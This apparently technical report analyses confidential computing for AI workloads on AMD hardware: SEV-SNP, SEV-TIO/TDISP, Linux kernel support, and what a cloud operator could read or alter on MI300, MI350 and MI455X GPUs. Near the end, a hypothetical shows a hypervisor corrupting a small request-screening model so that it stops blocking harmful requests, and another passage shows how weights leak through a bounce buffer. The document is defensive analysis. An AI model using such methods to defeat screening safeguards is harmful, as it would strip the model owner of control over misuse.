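Once the guest has admitted the accelerator, the two can exchange data through private memory without a bounce buffer. The hypervisor can still change the host page tables or RMP entries while the accelerator is running. The accelerator's next request to an affected page then fails, and the processor "fences" the guest, blocking all traffic between it and every device on the accelerator's root complex, the part of the processor that connects a group of PCIe devices. The guest's writes to device registers are discarded, and its reads return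 all ones.

A single bad page can therefore stop a guest that is using several accelerators. To recover, the hypervisor has to unbind all the guest's devices on that root complex, clear the fence and bind them again. The guest can then repeat its checks.

When the hypervisor unbinds an accelerator, the ASP withdraws the accelerator's access and sends it a command to return to the Unlocked state, which should erase the guest's data, including model weights. If the accelerator does not respond, the hypervisor can force the unbinding. The ASP then releases the accelerator without confirmation that it has erased the weights, and only the accelerator's own firmware protects them from the next user.

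Unbinding is also when Delayed Posted Redirection, one of the IDE flaws disclosed in December 2025, becomes dangerous, because the hypervisor chooses when to reassign the device.

The hypervisor can disconnect the accelerator when no guest is using any part of it. The ASP deletes the link keys from the processor and ends the SPDM session, and the hypervisor can then reclaim the memory it lent. The ASP won't disconnect a device that is still bound to a guest, or retire a guest that still has a device. These restrictions prevent an accelerator from keeping its access to memory after the guest that approved it is retired.

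### Denial of service and loss of confidentiality

The hypervisor can stop the model company's work at every stage. It can ignore the accelerator, drop SPDM messages, trigger a fence or unbind the device in the middle of a request. The company might lose hours of training, but none of these actions exposes weights or prompts to the operator. AMD's design allows them because a cloud operator must be able to recover its hardware when a customer's VM crashes or the customer stops paying.

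The operator could read the data only if the guest approved the wrong device, the AMD Secure Processor (ASP) or the accelerator had a flaw, or the operator had physical access to the server.

A flaw in fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors lets the hypervisor interfere with the ASP, which is supposed to constrain the hypervisor. AMD's security bulletin *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* reports that researchers found a hypervisor-controlled setting that makes the ASP bypass the processor's caches. The ASP may then copy stale data from main memory and lose the guest's most recent changes. This threatens the integrity of the guest's data rather than its secrecy. The researchers did not target SEV-TIO, but SEV-TIO gives the ASP more to do, so the ASP's correctness matters more.

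Physical attacks are a more direct threat to confidentiality. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025) acknowledged that researchers had placed a probe on a server's memory bus and compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data while the server was running. AMD does not plan a fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. This limits what the model company gains from IDE, since an operator who cannot read the encrypted PCIe link could instead attack main memory, which the weights pass through on their way to the accelerator.

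### Which processors and devices support it

AMD's developer page lists the features that each EPYC series added. The page now calls SEV-TIO "Trusted I/O".

| EPYC series | Main additions for confidential virtual machines |
|---|---|
| 7001 | Encrypted guest memory |
| 7002 | Encryption of a guest's processor registers when it stops running |
| 7003 | SEV-SNP, with guest attestation |
| 8004 and 9004 | Stronger memory encryption, also covering memory attached over CXL |
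| 8005 | Ciphertext hiding and other refinements |
| 9005 | Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO) |
| 9006 | A new root-of-trust design and mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks |

EPYC 9004 servers cannot gain SEV-TIO through a software update, because IDE needs circuits in the processor's PCIe controllers. The 9005 series, code-named Turin, was the first to have these circuits, as HotHardware's *AMD EPYC 9005 5th-Gen Turin Zen 5 CPUs Arrive* reported at its launch. Its successor, the 9006 series or Venice, is now shipping, according to XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*. The developer page lists only what is new in each series, so the 9006 presumably keeps Trusted I/O.

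Owning a 9005 server isn't enough either. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) says that protection for devices works "depending on platform and device support". Server makers or cloud providers also have to enable AMD's security features.

The firmware interface has changed more slowly than the hardware. AMD published a white paper in March 2023 and the first specification, revision 0.70, that May. Revision 0.91, released in July 2025, changed the commands and return codes and included a new description of how the system operates. AMD still labels it a technical preview and warns that later versions may break compatibility. The developer page still listed 0.91 as the current revision in August 2026.

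Public evidence of working devices comes mainly from Kardashevskiy's messages to Linux developers. Kardashevskiy (2025), in *TSM*, describes a full sequence on Turin, from encrypting the link to giving the device access to private memory. He does not name his test devices, but says that versions without TDISP already exist. His code delivered the device's evidence to the guest but did not yet examine it, so the prototype gave the device access to private memory without the checks that are supposed to come first.

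A year later, Kardashevskiy reported that one of his test devices did not use protected registers for its main function, and he added a way to test them by hand. Linux 6.19 included AMD's link encryption but only "skeleton support" for binding, according to the merge message for the new device-security code.

None of these messages describes an AI accelerator running a model through SEV-TIO or gives performance figures. AMD says its Instinct MI400 GPUs will bring TDISP to its own accelerators.

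## Is the Linux software for trusted devices ready?

Linux does not yet fully support TDISP. The mainline kernel, which distributions build on, can encrypt the PCIe link between an AMD EPYC processor and a device. As of late 2026, most of the code that lets a guest inspect an accelerator and give it access to private memory appears to be outside the mainline kernel, in patches on mailing lists and in the chip makers' own copies of the kernel.

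### Why the hardware depends on the kernel

On a Linux server, the kernel sends commands to the AMD Secure Processor and its counterparts. KVM, the kernel's hypervisor, runs the guest, and QEMU provides the guest's virtual hardware. The guest often runs Linux too, and its kernel runs the accelerator's driver. If either kernel lacks the code for TDISP, the accelerator remains untrusted even if it and the processor support TDISP.

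In a confidential virtual machine, Linux normally treats private memory as unreadable by devices, so it sends all DMA through a bounce buffer. It would do this even if the processor had given the accelerator access to that memory. Three of the nine guest patches that Kardashevskiy posted in February 2026 change this behaviour for devices that use TDISP.

The host needs more work. *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* (Williams, 2025), an abstract for a developer meeting called the Linux Plumbers Conference, lists seven parts of Linux that need changes, including KVM, the core PCI code, and VFIO and IOMMUFD, the interfaces through which QEMU hands a physical device to a guest. Williams wrote that these changes would only bring Linux to "the starting line", with attestation, policy and error recovery to follow.

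### One framework for several processors

PCI/TSM is the kernel's shared code for trusted devices. AMD is developing it with Intel, Arm and RISC-V developers, although their TSMs are quite different. AMD's TSM is the AMD Secure Processor, which the kernel addresses as a PCI device. Intel's is a software module that runs in a protected mode of the main processor, so the kernel has no hardware device to address and Intel's patches create a virtual one. According to the patch description that Tng (2026) reviewed in *coco/tdx-host*, Arm will probably need one too. RISC-V's design also puts a small TSM beneath the hypervisor.

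The host's work around the TSM is much the same on every processor. It has to find devices that support TDISP, carry SPDM messages to their mailboxes, allocate encrypted streams and track which guest has which device. PCI/TSM contains common code for these jobs, and each chip maker adds a driver for its own TSM.

*PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) gives two reasons for having the TSM set the link keys, although it would be simpler for Linux to do so. First, the guest will later ask the TSM to certify the device, and it cannot rely on keys from the host's kernel, which is outside the guest's trust boundary. Second, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to load keys into the root port.

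### The four phases

The developers divided the work into phases so that they could merge it in manageable pieces.

| Phase | What the code does | What a user gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Link encryption | The host has the TSM authenticate a device and encrypt its PCIe link | Some protection against probes on the link, even without a confidential virtual machine |
| 2. Lock and accept | The guest has the device locked, reads its interface report and moves it to Run | The guest decides whether the device joins its trusted boundary |
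| 3. Secure register access and DMA | KVM and IOMMUFD connect the device's registers and the guest's private memory | The accelerator can fetch weights and prompts without a bounce buffer |
| 4. Device attestation | The guest obtains the device's certificates and measurements | The guest's owner can reject a counterfeit device or outdated firmware |

Phase 1 is useful to a company that runs its own servers and worries about tampering. It does much less for the model company in a rented data centre, because the operator's kernel still controls the accelerator.

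Attestation comes last, so an unfinished version with only the first three phases would let a guest give an accelerator access to private memory without establishing who made the accelerator or which firmware it runs. The model company would get most of the speed, but without those checks it would have no good reason to release its keys.

### What has reached the mainline kernel

On 5 December 2025 Williams asked Torvalds to pull the shared core and AMD's link encryption, about 4,300 new lines, into Linux 6.19. A notice from pr-tracker-bot (2025) confirmed the merge a day later. The merged code did not let guests use trusted devices. Three vendors had working implementations of the first phase, but the request included only AMD's. Williams expected the other architectures to follow in the next release, which became Linux 7.0.

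AMD's phase 2 patches followed on 25 February 2026. With them, an administrator inside the guest writes to one file to lock the accelerator and to another to accept it, then loads its driver. According to Kardashevskiy, DMA to private memory "should work right away" after that. But his patches do not apply to the mainline kernel on their own. They build on a staging tree, where the vendors test shared code before proposing it to Torvalds, and they need host code that AMD keeps in its own tree.

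Intel was still on the first phase. In late March 2026 Xu Yilun, an Intel engineer, posted the second version of 31 patches for link encryption with TDX Connect. Thirteen of them prepare the kernel for a new kind of TDX module function that runs for a long time and has to tolerate interruptions. The rest are the driver itself. Xu was aiming for Linux 7.1 and called that target "quite aggressive". Tng was still commenting on this version on 4 July, after the 7.1 development cycle had ended, though only to correct a term. In June, Hansen (2026) sent Torvalds the main set of TDX changes for the next release, *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, which centred on updating the TDX module without a reboot. Link encryption could still have gone into 7.2, because Xu planned to send it by another route.

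Arm's work is at an earlier stage. Kumar K.V (2026) posted a fourth version of the guest-side patches, *coco/TSM*, in April, still marked as a request for comments. The patches follow a beta specification for Arm's trusted firmware. On the host side, developers were still working in October on a more basic requirement, KVM support for Arm's confidential virtual machines.

As of early December 2026, the latest Linux release is 7.3, which came out on 18 October (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Linux 7.4 had reached only its second test version by 8 November (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.4-rc2*).

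Linux 7.3 probably offers guests no more support for trusted devices than 6.19 did. The Linux kernel's commit history shows no change to *drivers/pci/tsm.c*, the main file of the shared framework, between November 2025 and the fifth test version of 7.2. Adding guest support would very likely have changed that file. On 7 October, when the contents of 7.3 were nearly final, the programme of the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Computing MC* (2026) listed "TDISP Infrastructure" and "SEV-TIO support" among merged features, but not TDX Connect. It listed the software architecture for trusted devices as ongoing work. LWN's highlights of the release, reproduced in *Linux 7.3 released* (Holwerda, 2026), do not mention trusted devices, although a list of highlights could easily omit a small merge.

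### What KVM, QEMU and the distributions still lack

The biggest gap is phase 3. When a guest asks the TSM to validate an accelerator's registers, the request passes through KVM, then QEMU, then IOMMUFD before reaching the TSM. In May 2026 kernel developers were reviewing the fifth version of the IOMMUFD part and still disagreed about the request format. QEMU needs a settled kernel interface before it can add stable support, so an unmodified QEMU can probably attach an accelerator to a confidential virtual machine only as an untrusted device.

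Distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux inherit these gaps. A distribution that builds on Linux 7.3 can offer link encryption on AMD servers if it enables the option. To offer more, it would have to add unmerged patches to its kernel and QEMU, then maintain them as the interfaces change.

Some devices can't use even the first phase. Alistair Francis, a developer working on device authentication, pointed out in May 2026 that the merged code works only with devices that support IDE or TDISP, so an accelerator that can prove its identity over SPDM but can't encrypt its link can't use PCI/TSM. Francis proposed a workaround but was unsure of it, and in June he was still waiting for Williams's opinion.

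More work remains after the basic phases. *SEV-TIO implementation challenges* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), an October talk, covers several problems on AMD's processors. One is how the IOMMU and KVM should handle huge pages, the large blocks of memory that make address translation faster. Another is clearing old translations from the IOMMU's cache, which requires what Kardashevskiy calls "a hack" on the EPYC 9005 series but has a proper fix on the 9006 series. He also planned to explain how one device could use private and shared memory at the same time.

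Some accelerators that connect over CXL make their own memory directly available to the processor, through a part of the protocol that ordinary TDISP device assignment does not cover. Another talk at the October conference described an extension of Arm's design to protect this memory.

### The disputes over the design

TDISP requires the guest to inspect a device after it is locked but doesn't specify who should request the lock. Kardashevskiy's slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference left two options open. The host could lock and start the device when binding it to the guest, or the guest could initiate both steps. In later patches, every device starts out as shared, and the guest decides which ones to lock and accept. Williams notes that these steps must be coordinated with loading the driver and setting up registers and DMA, which happen inside the guest.

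The dispute over request formats is about how much the vendors can share. *iommufd/vdevice* (Williams, 2026) describes two choices. The kernel could define common commands for reading evidence, validating registers and changing a device's state, with a few extra commands that only AMD needs to turn DMA on and off. Or it could give AMD, Intel and Arm a separate set each. Williams, by then at NVIDIA, leaned towards separate sets, arguing that the software already needs vendor-specific commands to create a confidential virtual machine. With separate sets, QEMU would need more code for each vendor, and the shared framework would cover less of the path.

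There is more agreement on how evidence should reach the guest's kernel. In both AMD's design and Arm's patches, the guest checks the evidence the host supplies against hashes from the trusted firmware. Arm's patches turn on DMA only after this check succeeds, which brings part of phase 4 forward.

The kernel then has to pass the evidence to a program that applies the owner's policy. In 2024, developers agreed to use netlink, a messaging interface between the kernel and ordinary programs. At the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025), they planned to ask whether that agreement still held and to review the attestation procedure, which differs between devices that only authenticate themselves and devices that a TSM manages. The schedule for the conference's *Confidential Computing MC* (2025) also lists a session on a proposed standard token for the evidence.

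Microsoft's Starks (2025), in *Discussion*, questioned whether the guest's Linux kernel should do this work. The alternative is a paravisor, a small layer of trusted software that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, beneath its operating system. Starks was particularly concerned with migration, in which a cloud provider moves a running virtual machine to another server. The guest then gets a different physical device and has to establish trust in it again without interrupting its workload. A paravisor could hide much of this from Linux, but the customer would have to trust the paravisor too.

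### Mainline and vendor trees

A feature can be in use well before mainline Linux supports it. AMD publishes kernel branches with its unmerged host and guest code. Arm does the same, and Kumar K.V's *ARM CCA Device Assignment support* also provides a modified kvmtool, a small alternative to QEMU. These branches let a chip maker test new hardware without waiting for its competitors to agree on an interface.

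A cloud provider could run its servers on a kernel built from such a tree and sell trusted accelerators that mainline does not yet support. The state of mainline is therefore poor evidence of what a particular cloud can do. It is a better guide to what customers can run on their own servers, or move between providers without changing their software.

An unmerged patch also poses different risks in the host and the guest. The model company does not trust the host's kernel, so experimental host code may crash its work but should not expose its weights. The guest's kernel is inside the trusted boundary, so if the company takes that kernel from a vendor tree, it must trust code that mainline's maintainers have not accepted. Its verifier also needs the correct measurements for that build.

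## What is protected when an MI300 or MI350 GPU is attached to a confidential virtual machine?

TDISP needs support at both ends of the PCIe link. AMD's EPYC 9005 processors support it on the host, but AMD's white papers, data sheets and setup guides for the MI300 and MI350 series do not mention TDISP support in the GPU. A confidential virtual machine protects a model's weights only until it sends them to one of these GPUs, because the GPU has no documented way to receive them confidentially.

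### What AMD documents for each GPU

The MI300X and MI325X use AMD's CDNA 3 architecture, and the MI350X, MI355X and MI350P use its successor, CDNA 4. The MI350P is a card that fits a PCIe slot, while the others are modules that server makers mount eight to a board.

| GPU | Memory | Maximum partitions | Security features AMD documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 192 GB | 8 | Isolation between virtual machines |
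| MI325X | 256 GB | 8 | Isolation between virtual machines |
| MI350X and MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | The same, plus secure boot, device identity and protected links between GPUs |
| MI350P | 144 GB | 4 | The same, with "GPU communication" in place of links between GPUs |

SR-IOV, the PCI-SIG standard for dividing a device into virtual functions, isolates customers who share an MI300X. An operator can split the GPU into eight partitions of 24 GB and give each to a different customer. According to AMD's CDNA 3 white paper, SR-IOV prevents one virtual function from reading another's data or state. The paper describes no other protection against snooping. AMD's data sheets for the MI300X and MI325X have no security sections.

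AMD lists more security features for the next generation. According to AMD's data sheet for the MI350X, secure boot ensures that the GPU runs only trusted firmware, and a related feature covers updates and recovery. The GPU also has an identity based on DICE, a standard method for deriving a chip's keys from a built-in secret and hashes of its firmware. AMD describes the MI355X in the same words.

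These features help a buyer detect a counterfeit GPU or one with altered firmware. They do not stop the host from reading the memory of a genuine GPU with genuine firmware. AMD doesn't explain how a guest would obtain the GPU's attestation evidence, or how it would verify that the evidence came from the GPU it is using. AMD calls the feature "platform-level" attestation, which suggests it is mainly for whoever manages the server.

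AMD's claims about encrypted links are harder to assess. In the MI350X data sheet, AMD promises "security" for Infinity Fabric, its scale-up link. In the data sheet for the eight-GPU MI355X platform, it claims that the GPUs encrypt their high-speed communication. AMD names no cipher and does not explain who holds the keys or whether encryption is on by default. For the MI350P, AMD (2026) claims only that the card can "encrypt GPU communication", without identifying the link. If AMD meant the PCIe link to the processor, encrypting it would be a major addition, but the brochure does not mention IDE, the PCIe standard for link encryption.

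AMD's white paper on CDNA 4 describes the Infinity Fabric links and the partitions in detail but does not mention encryption, attestation, SPDM, IDE, TDISP or a TEE. The omission looks deliberate because AMD claims a TEE with trusted I/O for the MI455X in its July 2026 paper on that GPU.

The older chips might contain security circuits that AMD has never described. That would not help a customer, because AMD has published no procedure for checking one of these GPUs and admitting it to a confidential guest.

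AMD's set-up instructions also appear to assume a trusted host. Its July 2026 guide to running the MI350X and MI355X under ESXi, VMware's hypervisor, includes SR-IOV and the IOMMU in its checklist of firmware settings, but not SEV-SNP (AMD, 2026). If Secure Boot, the check on what software a virtual machine starts, stops a driver from loading, AMD's guide for the MI350P suggests either enrolling new keys or turning Secure Boot off. Turning it off is a poor choice for a guest that has to prove which software it is running.

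AMD's tuning guide for the MI300X recommends disabling TSME, which encrypts all of a server's main memory with one key. TSME protects against someone who removes the memory modules. It is separate from SEV-SNP, so the recommendation doesn't rule out confidential virtual machines.

### A 140 GB model, from disk to GPU

Suppose the model company wants to serve a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 GB. They fit on one MI300X and leave 52 GB for the KV cache and other working data. The company rents an SEV-SNP guest, and the operator assigns the GPU to it.

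AMD's guides do not describe this combination, so the example assumes that the GPU's driver works with a bounce buffer. According to a reply in *TDX Confidential VM with non-CC GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, older NVIDIA GPUs can be attached to a confidential VM on an Intel processor through a bounce buffer, but the data on the GPU is not protected.

The table shows where the weights are at each step and whether the host can read them there. The last column is for a GPU that shares a key with the guest, such as an H100 in confidential mode.

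| Step | MI300X | GPU that shares a key with the guest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The disk holds the encrypted file | No | No |
| 2. The disk controller copies the file into shared memory | No, it is still encrypted | No, it is still encrypted |
| 3. The guest receives the file's key and decrypts the weights in private memory | No | No |
| 4. The driver copies the weights into a bounce buffer | **Yes** | No, the driver encrypts them first |
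| 5. The GPU fetches them over PCIe | **Yes**, and so can a probe on the link | No |
| 6. The weights stay in GPU memory | **Yes**, as far as AMD's documents show | No, the GPU blocks the host |
| 7. Prompts and answers pass between guest and GPU | **Yes** | No |

The first three steps work as designed under SEV-SNP. At step 4 the guest has to put the weights in shared memory so that the GPU can fetch them. The guest could encrypt the weights again before copying them, but the MI300X would have no key to decrypt them. The guest and GPU would first have to agree on a key without the host learning it. AMD documents no such exchange, though researchers have tried to build one in software. SEV-TIO doesn't solve the problem either, because AMD designed it to bind only devices that support TDISP.

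A bounce buffer is normally much smaller than 140 GB, so the driver sends the weights through it in pieces. The host can copy each piece before the driver reuses the space, so the operator could obtain the complete model without breaking any encryption. PCIe Gen 5 carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction over 16 lanes, so the transfer would take at least a little over two seconds, and longer through a bounce buffer.

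The operator could also wait until the weights are on the GPU and read them there. AMD documents no MI300X feature that closes the address windows through which a host can normally reach a GPU's memory. Prompts are exposed in the same way. They reach the GPU as numbers representing word fragments, and anyone with the model's vocabulary file can turn them back into text.

Attestation would not show the model company that the GPU is unprotected. The SEV-SNP report covers only the guest and the processor, and both pass verification. A key broker that checks only this report will release the key at step 3, and the guest will then send the decrypted weights to the GPU. To prevent this, the company has to require evidence from the GPU as well, but the MI300X has no documented way to supply it.

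For the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, with one GPU per confidential virtual machine, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a bounce buffer that holds only ciphertext. This card's memory chips are outside the GPU package, where they are easier to probe, so the GPU also encrypts the data it stores in them.

### Why isolation between tenants does not keep out the operator

An SR-IOV device has virtual functions, which customers receive, and a physical function, which controls the whole device and normally stays with the host. AMD's CDNA 3 paper states that a virtual function cannot read the physical function or another virtual function, but it does not state that the physical function cannot read the virtual ones.

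According to the ESXi guide, the hypervisor owns the physical GPUs and runs AMD's host driver, which creates the virtual functions. The operator's administrators decide how many virtual functions to create and which virtual machine receives them, and can monitor and configure the GPUs with AMD's management tool on the host. This boundary prevents one customer from reading another's prompts as long as the host's software works as intended. It offers no documented protection against malicious host software or an intruder who controls it, because both are already on the privileged side.

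A customer running a large model often does not share its GPUs with other customers. In the configuration that AMD supports under ESXi, a single virtual machine receives all eight GPUs, and AMD does not yet allow several virtual machines to share a GPU. AMD notes that the links between GPUs work only when each GPU has a single virtual function. A customer who needs eight linked GPUs is therefore their only user, and the main remaining threat is the operator.

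Even the 140 GB model needs a whole MI300X, since half of one has only 96 GB. The weights would fit on half of an MI355X or a whole MI350P, which each have 144 GB, but this would leave only 4 GB for everything else, including the KV cache.

### What "confidential AI on AMD" can mean

"Confidential AI on AMD" is ambiguous because AMD makes both processors and GPUs. The phrase is accurate for an AMD processor that runs the model by itself or is paired with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. AMD's documents don't support using it for an AMD processor paired with an MI300 or MI350 series GPU, though a reader might reasonably take it to mean an AMD processor with an AMD GPU.

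AMD's solution brief on confidential computing has the heading "AMD SEV makes confidential AI possible". SEV is a family of AMD processor technologies that includes SEV-SNP, and the brief credits the benefit to confidential virtual machines. In the 2025 e-book *The Confidential Computing Revolution*, AMD promises that nothing outside the TEE, including service providers, can see a user's data. This fairly describes a model that runs entirely on the processor. In one of the e-book's case studies, BeeKeeperAI's platform runs AI models on health and other sensitive data in confidential virtual machines and containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud. AMD doesn't mention a GPU in that example.

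The same e-book describes TDISP in fifth-generation EPYC processors as "ready for deployment" with "compatible devices", but doesn't name a compatible GPU. AMD's web page on confidential AI calls extending protection from "just the CPU" to accelerators a key challenge. It presents TDISP as the shared protocol for doing so, but doesn't name an Instinct product either.

Running a large language model on the CPU alone is possible but slow. To generate each token (a word or part of one) for a single user, the hardware must read nearly all the model's weights. The MI300X's memory supplies up to 5.3 terabytes per second, enough to read a model with 140 GB of weights about 38 times a second. An EPYC 9005 CPU's memory supplies roughly 0.6 terabytes per second, which limits the same model to about four tokens a second. Confidential AI on the CPU alone therefore suits small models and jobs that aren't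 urgent.

For large models, the established pairing is an AMD processor with NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* gives instructions for using an H100 with an AMD processor that has SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a more recent example, a Dell server with two EPYC processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, lists only NVIDIA models under confidential GPUs on its *Confidential Compute Hardware* page, and labels an EPYC server without one of these GPUs "cpu".

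The MI350P brochure of May 2026 comes closest to a misleading claim. AMD invites customers to combine the card with EPYC 9005 processors "to embrace Confidential AI using AMD SEV", and describes the pair as securing data in use inside TEEs. SEV, the only TEE technology the brochure names, is in the processor, but a customer could easily conclude that the GPU is inside the TEE too. The processor also has SEV-TIO, which is half of the necessary hardware, but AMD does not claim that the MI350P has the other half. Before relying on the brochure, a buyer should ask AMD whether the card supports TDISP and IDE, and how to verify its attestation report.

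### What a service on these GPUs could truthfully claim

A company that runs its service in an SEV-SNP guest with an MI300X could say that the operator cannot read the guest's memory, including encryption keys, stored conversations and any documents the guest processes without the GPU. It could add that other customers cannot read its part of the GPU. With an MI350X, it could also cite AMD's claim that the GPU runs only trusted firmware.

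A company that runs an AI service on an MI300 or MI350 attached to a confidential virtual machine could not truthfully say that the operator is unable to see prompts, answers or weights. It might promise that the operator will not look, and support the promise with contracts, audits and access logs. These may be enough for many customers, but they require trust in the operator, which confidential computing is meant to make unnecessary.

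The combination can still be useful if the model's weights are already public, since only the prompts then need protection. The guest can remove names and account numbers before sending text to the GPU, keep them in private memory, and restore them in the answer. The operator would still see the rest of the text, which might be enough to identify a patient with a rare disease.

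## What do AMD's MI455X GPU and Helios rack add?

The MI455X is the first Instinct GPU that AMD describes as supporting a trusted execution environment. If the feature works as AMD claims, a confidential virtual machine can send model weights to the GPU without exposing them to the data centre operator. AMD documents no way to do this on its earlier GPUs. It launched the MI455X in July 2026 along with Helios, a rack that joins 72 of these GPUs, and customers were running the first racks by November. AMD has published much less about how the protection works or how a customer can verify it.

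### What AMD claims

AMD's July paper on the MI455X covers security in a few short paragraphs. The GPU has a silicon root of trust that supports SPDM. AMD also says the GPU, like AMD's processors and network cards, supports a TEE with "Trusted I/O" to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data. Trusted I/O is AMD's current name for SEV-TIO.

The July paper does not name the protocol that admits the GPU to a guest. In an April paper for government customers, however, AMD says that the MI400 family, which includes the MI455X, extends the trusted domain to the GPU "via TDISP". The MI455X should therefore implement the device side of TDISP.

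In a July brochure on Helios, AMD (2026) adds "memory encryption", "universal link encryption" and "runtime attestation", but defines none of them. Runtime attestation presumably means that the GPU can produce fresh evidence during a job as well as at start-up, so a customer could notice if someone changed the firmware while the job was running.

Each of the 18 compute trays in a Helios rack holds four GPUs and one EPYC 9006 processor. Six more trays hold the switches that connect the GPUs. The table lists the places where weights and prompts could leak.

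| Place | Size or speed | Encryption AMD claims |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's main memory | 1 TB per tray | SEV-SNP memory encryption |
| Infinity Fabric link between processor and GPU | 128 GB per second each way | Presumably part of "universal link encryption" |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 432 GB per GPU | None that AMD names specifically |
| Scale-up links between GPUs | 1.8 TB per second each way, per GPU | AES-256-GCM, optional |
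| Network cards that lead to other racks | Up to 300 GB per second each way, per GPU | Presumably part of "universal link encryption" |

### How a guest's protection extends over several GPUs

Helios connects its GPUs with UALoE (Ultra Accelerator Link over Ethernet), a scale-up link that lets one GPU read and write another's memory over Ethernet hardware. When encryption is on, a cryptographic unit in each GPU's UALoE interface encrypts outgoing data, and the receiving GPU decrypts it and can detect any alteration.

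AMD says that when a guest uses several GPUs, its security domain is "transparently extended" to cover the traffic between them. "Transparently" suggests that the model company does not have to change its software. The guest would admit each GPU, and the hardware would then protect the data the GPUs send each other.

This traffic passes through equipment that AMD does not make. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies the 12 switches and more than 550 retimers (chips that clean up weak signals) per rack. AMD puts the encryption in the GPUs, so the switches and retimers probably handle only ciphertext. In that case, the model company does not need to trust Broadcom with its data. The switches still need readable addresses to deliver each packet, so an observer could probably see which GPUs are communicating and how much they send.

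AMD's paper does not explain who creates the encryption keys, or how one GPU establishes that another belongs to the same guest. According to AMD's overview of the Helios software, a program called AMD Fabric Manager configures the scale-up network. The operator would normally control this program. If Fabric Manager also distributed the keys, a dishonest operator could obtain them and read the traffic. If the guest or the AMD Secure Processor (ASP) created the keys after checking each GPU, the operator could interrupt the traffic but not read it.

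Fabric Manager also divides a rack into "virtual pods" of 4 to 72 GPUs, so several customers can share it. Virtual pods keep customers apart, much as SR-IOV does on a single GPU, but they do not by themselves keep out the operator who defines them. With encryption, if the operator assigned a GPU to the wrong pod, that GPU would not be able to decrypt the data it received.

A further problem is that the largest models would have to be split across several SEV-SNP guests. At Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, AMD said in August that it expected models of more than 10 trillion parameters this year, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 10 TB, which needs at least 24 GPUs, or six trays. Each tray has its own processor, and an SEV-SNP guest runs on a single server, so the model would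 need at least six guests. Each guest must verify that the others are genuine before sharing data with them.

AMD describes one guest with several GPUs, but its paper does not cover a group of guests that trust one another. NVIDIA's engineers listed binding separate components into one trusted system among the challenges they had met in multi-node attestation, so AMD will probably face it too.

Because encryption on the scale-up links is optional, the model company also needs evidence that the operator has turned it on. The GPU's attestation report would be the natural place for this evidence, but AMD's paper does not describe the report's contents. The paper also does not state how much encryption reduces speed. At Hot Chips, AMD reported a measured scale-up bandwidth of 3.2 TB per second, against a theoretical peak of 3.6, but ServeTheHome's account does not say whether encryption was on.

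### The Hot Chips footnote

In a second Hot Chips talk, on the design of the whole rack, AMD presented confidential computing as a feature that covers the EPYC processor, the MI455X and the network card together, according to ServeTheHome's live report, *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). AMD's slide listed secure boot, a root of trust based on DICE, "universal link encryption" with fast key rotation, and "SEV-SNP external memory encryption".

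Key rotation means replacing the encryption keys at regular intervals. AES-GCM needs this because it becomes unsafe if a sender reuses a counter value with the same key, and a link that carries terabytes per second uses up counter values quickly. Rotation also limits how much data an attacker could decrypt with one stolen key.

Including the network card in the protected area matters for jobs that span several racks. A training run on 144 GPUs needs two racks, and data passes between them through the network cards. If the cards were outside the protected area, the GPUs or processors would have to encrypt this data before it reached them.

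According to a footnote on the same slide, a malicious hypervisor can undermine some integrity guarantees on the current MI455X, although the data and the model remain confidential.

Confidentiality means that the operator cannot read the data, and integrity that the operator cannot change it, or replace it with an older copy, without being detected. The footnote, as ServeTheHome reports it, does not specify which guarantees fail or what the hypervisor would have to do, so the following example shows only what such a weakness could allow.

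Suppose the model company runs two models on the same GPU. The large one answers questions, while a small one screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. If the hypervisor could overwrite part of the GPU's memory, even with random data, it might damage the small model enough that it stopped blocking anything. The operator could then pose as an ordinary customer and send requests that the company meant to refuse. The company would have lost control over how people use its model, even though the weights of both models were still secret.

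A subtler attack would be possible if the hypervisor could restore an earlier copy of a block of memory. A doctor's question about one patient might then get an answer based on another patient's record. The attestation report might not reveal either attack, because it normally describes the GPU's firmware and configuration, which neither attack would change.

A loss of integrity can also lead to a leak. For example, a hypervisor that could change where the GPU writes its answers might redirect them to shared memory, which the host can read. AMD's statement that confidentiality holds implies that its design blocks such routes, but outside experts can't confirm this without knowing what the weakness is.

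The MI455X may be at a stage similar to one AMD's CPUs went through. The first versions of SEV encrypted a guest's memory, but AMD added strong protection against replayed data and remapped memory only with SEV-SNP, according to AMD's developer page. ServeTheHome's use of the word "current" suggests that AMD intends to fix the problem, though the fix could be a firmware update or a new version of the chip.

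The footnote is hard to reconcile with the July paper, in which AMD claimed both confidentiality and integrity for the GPU's TEE. In its July brochure, AMD promised only "data and model confidentiality", which is closer to what it said in August. The weakness would not necessarily violate the TDISP standard, which makes protecting device memory against tampering optional.

A model company that used the MI455X today could partly compensate by repeating a random sample of requests on its own machine and comparing the answers. This check would probably reveal a badly damaged model, but it could miss a brief change aimed at one customer.

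### How can TDISP work over Infinity Fabric?

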